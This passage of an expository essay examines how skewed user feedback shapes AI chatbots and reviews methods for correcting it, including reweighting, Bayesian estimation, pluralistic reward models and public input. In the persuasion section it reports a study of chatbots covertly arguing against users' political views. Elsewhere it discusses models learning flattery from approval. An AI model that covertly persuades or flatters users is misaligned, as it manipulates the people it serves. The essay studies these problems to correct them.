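Here p_seen favours items that h predicts the user will like, q is an unbiased draw from everything available, and ε is the share of items that come from that draw. If ε is zero and the filter is strict, the user sees only items that h predicts they will like, so their feedback can reveal that they dislike some of those items but not that they would have liked an item the filter excluded.

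Suppose the care robot has 200 topics for conversation over coffee. Half of them are good topics, each of which 60 per cent of residents enjoy, and half are poor ones, which only 40 per cent enjoy. In each round the robot tries every remaining topic on ten residents and drops any that fewer than five of them enjoy. On average, this is what happens:

| | Good topics left | Poor topics left | Good topics as a share of those left |
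|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After round 1 | 83 | 37 | 69% |
| After round 2 | 70 | 13 | 84% |
| After round 3 | 58 | 5 | 92% |

Residents now enjoy 58 per cent of the robot's suggestions, up from 50, but the robot has dropped 42 good topics. Gardening, for example, may have been dropped because it came up on a morning when most of the gardeners were outside. Ten more residents rate each surviving topic in the second round, so a poor topic that got through the first by luck can still be dropped, but gardening is never suggested again. Keeping all the old ratings would make the robot less likely to drop good topics later, but it would not bring back those already dropped.

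*Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* (Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto, 2020) uses simulations to measure a system's blind spot, defined as the relevant items that the system gives less than a 50 per cent chance of being relevant and may therefore hide. A filter left 4 per cent of the relevant items in the blind spot when the data were artificial, with liked and disliked items in two fairly distinct clusters, and 75 per cent when the data were real film ratings.

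The second figure probably reflects the system's weak predictions as much as the loop. The system had data only on each film's genres, which are a poor guide to whether someone will like it. The simulated user also had fixed tastes and never looked for films elsewhere. Still, the mechanism doesn't depend on these details, and it also applies to chatbots, as when Meta's raters could choose only among secular answers.

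### Counting the same opinion twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) criticise the laboratory evidence, including the experiments with faces, for using artificial tasks that don't represent ordinary use, and point out that it doesn't explain how a whole population could become stuck. In their own model, a number of people repeatedly take measurements to estimate the same unknown quantity. An AI adviser combines everybody's beliefs and reports the result, which each person treats as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinion.

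With N − 1 people and one adviser, the outcome depends on

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ is how much the adviser trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the adviser. A value of 1 means taking the other's belief at face value. If the product is above 1, the group becomes confident of a wrong answer, however many measurements its members make. Each new measurement adds a fixed amount of evidence, while the echo of old opinions multiplies every time it goes round, so early errors eventually swamp everything else.

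With 100 people, both kinds of trust need only exceed 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. But they add that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows, which can make the condition much harder to meet. If the adviser gives each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, the product is λ₂, and the group gets stuck only if people trust the adviser more than its stated confidence warrants. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

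Qiu and colleagues then simulated all four steps with 100 agents, each a copy of the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised what they all believed. Their opinions converged, and in one run two opposed camps had become a single narrow cluster after 200 rounds. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and copies of one model agree easily, as in the naming games.

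In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with ChatGPT, the diversity of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower. This would be expected if models trained on recent human data were narrowing what people think about. In some cases, however, diversity rose over time. A new version may also attract different users or be used for different tasks, so a drop in diversity doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's beliefs changed.

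### Taking up a model's vocabulary

Communications of the ACM reports that phrases from chatbots and predictive text, such as "sounds good", increasingly appear in daily conversation. The claim is hard to test because people said "sounds good" long before chatbots did, and chatbots learned it from them.

The rise of "delves" in PubMed abstracts doesn't show that scientists have adopted the word, because a model may have written or edited the abstracts. Speech is better evidence if the speaker isn't reading a script that a model drafted. Even then, the word may already have been spreading, or the speaker may have picked it up from colleagues who never use a chatbot. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to take similar people, assign some of them to use a chatbot, and compare the two groups' unscripted speech.

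The tangram games support the idea only modestly, since people and GPT-5 converged less in their wording than pairs of people did. People may also come to dislike a model's habits, as Juzek and Ward's participants perhaps did with "delve". If raters come to dislike a habit too, the fourth step of the loop would weaken it.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide the best evidence that the third step can be weak in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbots began to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept an unmodified chatbot for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had one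 openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, that corresponds to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert arguments may have had no effect.

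One reason is that the topic rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. By contrast, the people judging faces saw the network's answer 300 times. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive the arguments, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

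The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.10 three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore change attitudes if people talk about the subject at length.

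These results are more reassuring about political opinions than about manners. A chatbot can bring up basic income only when the subject is relevant, but it can flatter people or sound certain in almost every answer. The experiment did not test whether eight weeks of flattery or certain-sounding answers would change what people expect from an adviser.

Users with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to go on using it. If such people leave, they stop giving feedback, and the developer hears mainly from those who didn't mind. Velez and colleagues also had a reward model score replies to the same messages, and it scored the covert ones 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive ones. Training on approval might therefore remove the persuasion that users recognise most easily and leave the rest.

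### Machine habitus

In *Machine Habitus* (2022), the sociologist Massimo Airoldi argues that a learning system absorbs dispositions from the society whose data it is trained on, and reproduces them when it ranks, recommends or answers. He borrows the term "habitus" from Pierre Bourdieu, who used it for the lasting dispositions that people acquire from their upbringing and social position, and that guide their tastes and conduct without much deliberation.

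This idea covers a case that the loop experiments would miss, in which a system helps to preserve a social pattern without exaggerating it, changing anyone's mind or being retrained. If a bank's software learns from past loans to turn down applicants from neighbourhoods its staff used to turn down, an experiment that tests for growing bias will find none. The idea also suggests why models from different companies may share a slant, such as the secular one that Zhang and colleagues found. The models' developers drew on overlapping text, and probably on similar kinds of people.

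This explanation is hard to test, though. A society contains many dispositions, and the idea alone does not predict which ones a system will absorb, or how much comes from the text, the raters or the company's own decisions. It also fits some of the measurements badly. Bourdieu's habitus carries over from one area of life to another, but Zhao and colleagues found that a model may show a trained habit under one prompt and hardly at all under others. "Reproduction" is also the wrong word when a system greatly exaggerates a slight leaning, as the network did with the sad faces.

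## Correcting for unrepresentative feedback

A developer with skewed feedback can collect ratings from people who would otherwise stay silent, or give some ratings more weight than others. The developer can also train separate models for people who disagree, change the rule that combines their preferences, or test the model against a measure other than user approval. These corrections don't replace each other, since even a perfectly representative sample of users includes people who enjoy flattery, and their ratings can still reward it.

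### Asking the people who stay silent

The simplest correction is to ask people chosen at random. In the example of the vocal tenth, 68 per cent of the 290 volunteers supported the agreeable style, compared with 44 per cent of all users. If the developer had picked 290 users at random and all of them had answered, the result would usually have been within 6 percentage points of the true figure.

In practice, some people ignore the question. Suppose the chatbot asks all 10,000 users for a rating, and 60 per cent of the vocal tenth and 30 per cent of everyone else respond. The developer then gets 3,300 responses, of which 1,560, or 47 per cent, favour the agreeable style. Most of the error has gone because the vocal group is now only twice as likely to respond as the others, compared with 20 times before. However, this method interrupts all 10,000 users, and some will give a polite five out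 of five just to dismiss the question.

A random sample of users still leaves out people who don't use the system. Anthropic (2026) reached them with a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025. YouGov, which carried out the survey, set quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity within each state, then weighted the answers to match the census. Only about 6 per cent of respondents used AI every day both at work and at home, and they were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated. They were also less worried than the general public about every harm listed in the survey. A company that listened only to its most frequent users would therefore underestimate how much the public worries about AI.

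Even a survey of this size is imprecise about small groups. The national margin of error was 0.6 percentage points, but in Wyoming it was 9.1. Precision depends on how many people in a group respond, so a developer needs nearly as many Telugu speakers as English speakers to learn equally well what each group thinks of its answers. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes making better use of a limited budget by considering people's welfare when choosing whose preferences to collect next.

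Anthropic also asked people about their hopes, their fears and regulation, which is much easier than having 52,000 people compare chatbot answers. But a developer can't learn how blunt a chatbot should be with someone from that person's fear of losing their job.

### Weighting the ratings that arrive

If a developer can't get more ratings, it can reweight the ones it has. Inverse propensity weighting divides each rating by the probability that a user like the one who gave it would give a rating. A rating from someone with a 1 per cent chance of giving one counts as 100 ratings, on the assumption that 99 similar people gave none.

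| | Responses | Favour the agreeable style | Response propensity | Weighted responses | Weighted, in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocal tenth | 200 | 160 | 20% | 1,000 | 800 |
| Everyone else | 90 | 36 | 1% | 9,000 | 3,600 |
| All | 290 | 196 (68%) | | 10,000 | 4,400 (44%) |

This restores the correct 44 per cent. But if the developer thinks the quiet group's propensity is 2 per cent, the group's 90 responses count as only 4,500, and the estimate becomes 2,600 out of 5,500, or 47 per cent. If the developer guesses 0.5 per cent, the estimate is 42 per cent.

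Training magnifies these small errors. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that uses both styles equally, a correct count leads the trained model to give agreeable answers 8 per cent of the time, while a count of 47 per cent raises that to 25 per cent. The errors are this small only because the developer divides by the sum of the weights. If it divided by its known total of 10,000 users instead, the same two wrong guesses would give estimates of 26 and 80 per cent.

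Weighting also makes the result noisier, because it depends mostly on 90 people. The effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights) falls from 290 to about 110. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) names this noise and the need for accurate propensities as the method's main problems, and mentions clipping, or capping the weights, as one response. Capping them at 50 in the example would make the estimate less noisy but move it back to 47 per cent.

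A more serious failure occurs when the people who respond differ from the silent members of their own group. Suppose that quiet users who like the agreeable style respond 2 per cent of the time, and quiet users who don't like it respond 0.5 per cent of the time. The developer would correctly measure the group's overall rate as 1.1 per cent, apply the right weight for the group, and conclude that 73 per cent of all users want the agreeable style.

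*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measures how much bias remains after weighting when the true rate is known. The study tests models' written reasoning, and the bias comes from counting only cases where the final answer was correct. The pass rate was 50.7 per cent over all cases and about 58 per cent over the selected ones. Weighting by a propensity based on the number of reasoning steps lowered the estimate to 56.4 per cent, closing only 23 per cent of the gap. A more flexible version closed 34 per cent. Users' feedback is a different problem, but a developer who predicts response rates from one or two known characteristics should also expect much of the bias to remain.

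### When satisfaction decides who responds

How likely a user is to leave a thumbs rating often depends on how satisfied they are. Counts such as 9 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down could then fit many levels of satisfaction among users overall, so the developer needs more information about who responds.

Morandi and Viswanathan supply that information as priors, which are starting assumptions expressed as probability distributions. Their program first sorts conversations into topics. For each topic, it estimates the share of satisfied users and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The model is hierarchical, so estimates for topics with little feedback draw on the overall pattern. Finally, the program averages the topics, weighting each by its number of conversations, rated or unrated. Under the priors, about 7 per cent of satisfied users respond and dissatisfied users are about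 2.5 times as likely to, with considerable leeway. The priors leave the share of satisfied users almost unconstrained.

To test this, the researchers took 20,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored, hid the scores and simulated users who revealed some of the scores. In the conversations the researchers kept, 62.5 per cent of the answers counted as good. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from that figure, in percentage points.

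| Dissatisfied users' response rate, relative to satisfied users' | Plain average | Propensity weighting by topic | Bayesian estimate with priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The estimator stays within 4 to 13 points throughout, which is a large improvement when the bias is strong. When there is no such bias, it does worse than the plain average. In 50 further simulations with the limit at 10 times, its 95 per cent interval always contained the truth but was typically 40 points wide.

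The simulated users also behaved much as the model's priors assumed. With the limit at 10, the typical user was about 3 times as likely to respond when dissatisfied as when satisfied, close to the model's assumption of 2.5 times. If satisfied users respond more, as when people give a thumbs-up to a friendly goodbye, the prior pushes the estimate in the wrong direction.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that companies set the priors from their own counts by provisionally assuming that half of all users are satisfied. With 9 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, this implies that dissatisfied users respond at four ninths the rate of satisfied users. Correcting the observed odds of 9 to 4 by that ratio gives even odds, or 50 per cent. Any other counts would give the same result, because the calculation assumes it from the start. The priors are wide enough to allow different answers, and the researchers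 defend the shortcut for systems whose true quality lies between 30 and 70 per cent. But the deployed system they cite as their motivation was at 83 per cent by their own correction.

They also recommend checking the estimate against a small "anchor set" of conversations that people have judged independently. This is good advice, but it weakens the case for the method. If reviewers judged 300 randomly chosen conversations, the 95 per cent interval would be about 11 points wide, compared with 40 for the estimator. A company that can pay for this review would get a better overall figure from it, and could use its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to look for topics that need attention. The anchor set would also be drawn from all conversations, including the roughly half that the program discarded because they didn't fit any topic. The method also assumes that feedback is honest, so it offers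 no protection against trolls.

### Learning from what people did not copy

The previous method estimates a system's average quality. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* instead introduces ImplicitRM, which trains a reward model from behaviour such as copying an answer. For each answer, ImplicitRM estimates the probability that the user liked it and the probability that the user would take such an action if they liked it. An answer that nobody copied may have been liked by a user who wasn't going to copy, disliked by a user who would have copied a good answer, or disliked by a user who wasn't going to copy.

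Suppose the model estimates an 80 per cent chance that a user liked a consoling remark and a 10 per cent chance that a user who liked it would copy it. The probability that the user didn't copy the remark is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92, and the probability that the user liked it but didn't copy it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the remark isn't copied, the chance that the user liked it is therefore 0.72 / 0.92, or 78 per cent, and training counts it mostly as a success. For a recipe with the same 80 per cent starting estimate but a 90 per cent chance of copying, the chance that the user liked it falls to 29 per cent if it isn't copied. The program then adjusts both estimates and repeats the calculation.

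The researchers simulated this behaviour with three datasets in which the true ratings were known. They measured R², the share of the variation in true ratings explained by the reward model's predictions. With no correction, which meant treating every uncopied answer as bad, R² was 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55. Ordinary propensity weighting gave 0.06, 0.15 and 0.59, so it did worse than no correction on one dataset. ImplicitRM reached 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79, the highest of any method tested. Its advantage shrank when most satisfied users acted, because inaction then did suggest dissatisfaction.

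The better reward model also produced a safer chatbot. On HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.926 when trained with this reward model, compared with 0.838 with the uncorrected one and 0.906 with the best competing one.

But the method still has some of the ambiguity of thumbs ratings. If 8 per cent of users copy an answer, that could reflect an 80 per cent chance of liking it and a 10 per cent chance of acting, or a 10 per cent chance of liking it and an 80 per cent chance of acting. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes the program has assigned the right probabilities to the groups, which a company with only copying data can't verify. The method also treats every copy as approval, though people sometimes copy an answer to show a friend how bad it is.

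### Separate models and modelled juries

Even when feedback represents all users accurately, those users may want different things. Cobot's makers gave each user a separate policy, and companies could do the same for individual users or groups. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), developers who train separate reward models typically group raters by demographics or by patterns in their choices.

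The gain from tailoring to groups depends on how well the groups match people's tastes. If every user in the two-group example gets the majority's plainer style, 56 per cent get what they prefer. If the vocal tenth gets the agreeable style and everyone else the plain one, the share rises only to 62 per cent, because 3,600 people in the quiet group prefer the agreeable style and 200 in the vocal group prefer the plain one. Giving each person the style they prefer would satisfy everyone, but 8,910 of the 9,000 quiet users have given no feedback that would show which one that is.

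Researchers get round the lack of data by letting users share most of a model. A person's reward for an answer a becomes a weighted mixture of a few common components:

r_n(a) = w_n1 × V_1(a) + w_n2 × V_2(a) + …

Everyone shares the same components V, but each person n has their own weights w. If there are two components, one scoring comfort and the other candour, and the weights must add up to 1, the program has only one number to learn about each new user, so a few comparisons may be enough. But someone whose taste is not a mixture of the existing components, such as a user who mainly wants answers that mention faith, will get a poor approximation however many ratings they give.

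*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses personalised reward models of this kind as potential jurors, then filters them democratically and adapts the jury over time. A jury lets a developer decide openly whose views count. With one juror from the vocal tenth and nine from the rest, average support for the agreeable style is 44 per cent, no matter how many ratings each group sent in. But the jurors are only predictions of people's views, so if the quiet group's jurors are based on 90 people's ratings, seating nine of them adds no information beyond those ratings.

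*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for particular countries' points of view. It removes comparisons on which the minority and a global reward model agree, so that training concentrates on the differences. It then gives the divergent preferences lower weights, which seems sensible because a model trained only on what sets a country apart could exaggerate those differences.

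*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of a related failure, in which a model responds to a demographic label with stereotypes instead of observed preferences. A model can also match the overall spread of opinion while misrepresenting particular groups. For example, if half of all users want candour and the model is candid only with the other half, a check on the total would not detect the error.

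Privacy makes separate models harder to justify. The chatbot that advises pupils about college would serve poorer students better if it knew their background, but they would have to disclose their family's income. *APPA* (2026) notes that reward models for each group normally require gathering sensitive preference data in one place and become very expensive when there are many groups. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) learn the main directions in which people's preferences differ without knowing who gave which rating. Their method then uses a few comparisons from a new user to place that user along those directions. They tested it on simulated control tasks, not chatbots, and a new user still has to reveal some preferences to get a personal policy.

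The remaining risk is that each group is told what it wants to hear. If one group rewards answers that deny a medical finding, its own reward model will learn to prefer them, and the group will lose the corrections that other users' ratings might have provided. A reasonable limit is to let personal models control length, tone and examples but not factual claims. This limit will not always be easy to enforce, since training models to be warmer was enough to make them less accurate.

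### Choosing a rule for disagreement

If users share one model, the developer needs a rule for combining their preferences. Standard training in effect uses Borda count. For the woman investing in her friend's restaurant, Borda count favoured encouragement, although 60 of 100 raters preferred a question about losses. A rule that selects whichever answer beats every other in a direct comparison would choose the question, but it would not account for how strongly the other 40 raters felt.

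*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relates the choice of rule to a dispute in political philosophy between maximising total welfare, which it associates with John Harsanyi, and protecting minorities from harm, which it associates with John Rawls. Suppose answer X gives 90% of users a benefit of 0.9 and the other 10% a benefit of 0.2, while answer Y gives the same groups 0.6 and 0.5. X has the higher average benefit, at 0.83 against 0.59. A rule that protects the worst-off group favours Y, although compared with X, nine people each lose 0.3 for every person who gains 0.3.

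That seems too much to give up for a chatbot's tone, but not if the benefit of 0.2 stands for dangerous advice about medication. *APPA* compromises by tracking how well training has served each group so far and giving more weight to those that have fallen behind. In most of the configurations tested, this improved both the average and the result for the worst-served group. Any such rule can protect only the groups that the developer has defined.

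A developer can also postpone the choice. Siththaranjan's team proposed a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes the idea behind it as treating disagreement as something to learn rather than as noise. If an answer has a middling average score and a wide spread, the chatbot might then ask what the user wants.

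### Asking the public for principles

People can also help write the rules a model learns to follow, instead of rating its answers. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tested this for Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that were offensive or couldn't work, which left 275 statements.

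A program then sorted participants into opinion groups according to how they had voted, and found two. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose 90 per cent of a group of 900 people agree with a statement, but only 20 per cent of a group of 100 do. Overall support is 83 per cent, but the score, which multiplies the two groups' rates of support, is 0.18. A statement that 75 per cent of each group supports scores 0.56 and ranks higher. The researchers took the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the threshold at 0.723, or about 85 per cent agreement in each group. This scoring method protects the smaller of two opinion groups, but not a minority too small to form its own group.

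About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic was already using. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two otherwise identical models, one on each set of principles.

The public's model showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test, such as age, religion and disability, and scored practically the same in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. However, people who ask for an impartial chatbot may well get one whose answers are less like their own. The public's model gave answers to opinion polls that were 2 to 3 percentage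 points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

Both models also learned helpfulness from the same paid raters' judgements, so the public's principles applied to only part of the training. The researchers could not directly measure how faithfully either model followed its principles.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain their choices. Participants could write in their own language but had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants agreed with this model about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual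 or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent agreement is hard to interpret. OpenAI chose the prompts. The ranking model had learned from human preferences, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the document. Participants also judged each case without weighing the trade-offs between principles.

A researcher and an automated system separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, deferred some and set the rest aside. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included new guidelines on political content. One of the reviewers' concerns was that permissive rules might allow large-scale manipulation, which someone rating a single answer has no reason to think about. OpenAI did not show participants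 the final proposals. Public input changed the Model Spec, but we don't know how much it changed ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not report comparing models trained before and after the changes.

Many companies had no comparable document for the public to amend. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* listed no detailed specification for Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama, xAI's Grok or three leading Chinese models.

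### Checks that do not depend on approval

Even if all these corrections worked and every user's approval counted equally, the model could still learn to flatter, because people sometimes approve of answers that serve them badly. The people in Cheng's experiments did this, as did the random users in OpenAI's A/B tests.

One remedy is for developers to discard every version of a model that scores below a fixed minimum for accuracy, then choose among the rest by users' preferences. In Naveed and Fain's test of resistance to pressure, a minimum of 80 per cent would have eliminated all the personas except the objective one, which users liked least. But such tests cover only what their designers thought to ask, so a model could pass a test about life in the United States and still know very little about Ethiopia.

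Publishing the principles a model is meant to follow allows another kind of check. Joe Carlsmith, who helped to write Claude's constitution, argues, speaking for himself, that this lets outsiders distinguish intended behaviour from faults (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026). *SpecEval* (2025) applies this idea by testing whether models follow their own developers' published guidelines. Its judges are other models, which may share the blind spots of the models they assess.

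Experts can notice problems that users and tests miss, but their warnings help only if someone acts on them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI made behaviour problems a reason to block a model's launch even when users like the model, but the company still makes that decision itself. Anthropic has proposed mandatory independent safety tests for the most advanced models, and government power to block or recall dangerous ones. Blocking or recalling a chatbot would probably be too drastic if it is merely too agreeable.

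Long-term outcomes are closer to what users care about, but they take longer to measure and depend on many things besides the chatbot. Suppose 80 per cent of users immediately approve of one version's advice and 50 per cent approve of another's. A developer would need about 36 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If a year later 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other are glad they took the advice, the developer would need about 385 people per version for the same chance. The developer would also have to find them again, and those who lost their savings may be less willing to respond. Asking after a week or a month would be easier and would still catch some of the regret that Claude's users expressed after sending messages it had drafted.

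Critics of such checks can reply that the developer usually chooses the tests, the experts and the outcomes, and that principles written by a few employees in California are no more representative than ratings from a vocal tenth of users. Huang and colleagues start from a similar premise, that developers should not be the only ones who decide how models behave. The public seems to agree, since only 15 per cent of Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43 per cent who trusted independent experts.

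The reply is strong on questions of values or taste, such as how blunt a chatbot should be or whether it should discuss politics. It is weaker where an answer is right or wrong, because a miscalculated dose is dangerous even if the pharmacist who notices it is unrepresentative. OpenAI's participants disagreed with its rules about criticising conspiracy theories, and their views on how gently a chatbot should do so deserve weight, but their votes can't settle whether the moon landing happened.

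The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because people ask for different things when they write rules than when they rate answers. When Huang's participants could set principles, they asked for a chatbot that was "as unbiased and objective as possible". A developer who holds a model to that standard, even when users choose the flattering answer, can claim at least some public support.
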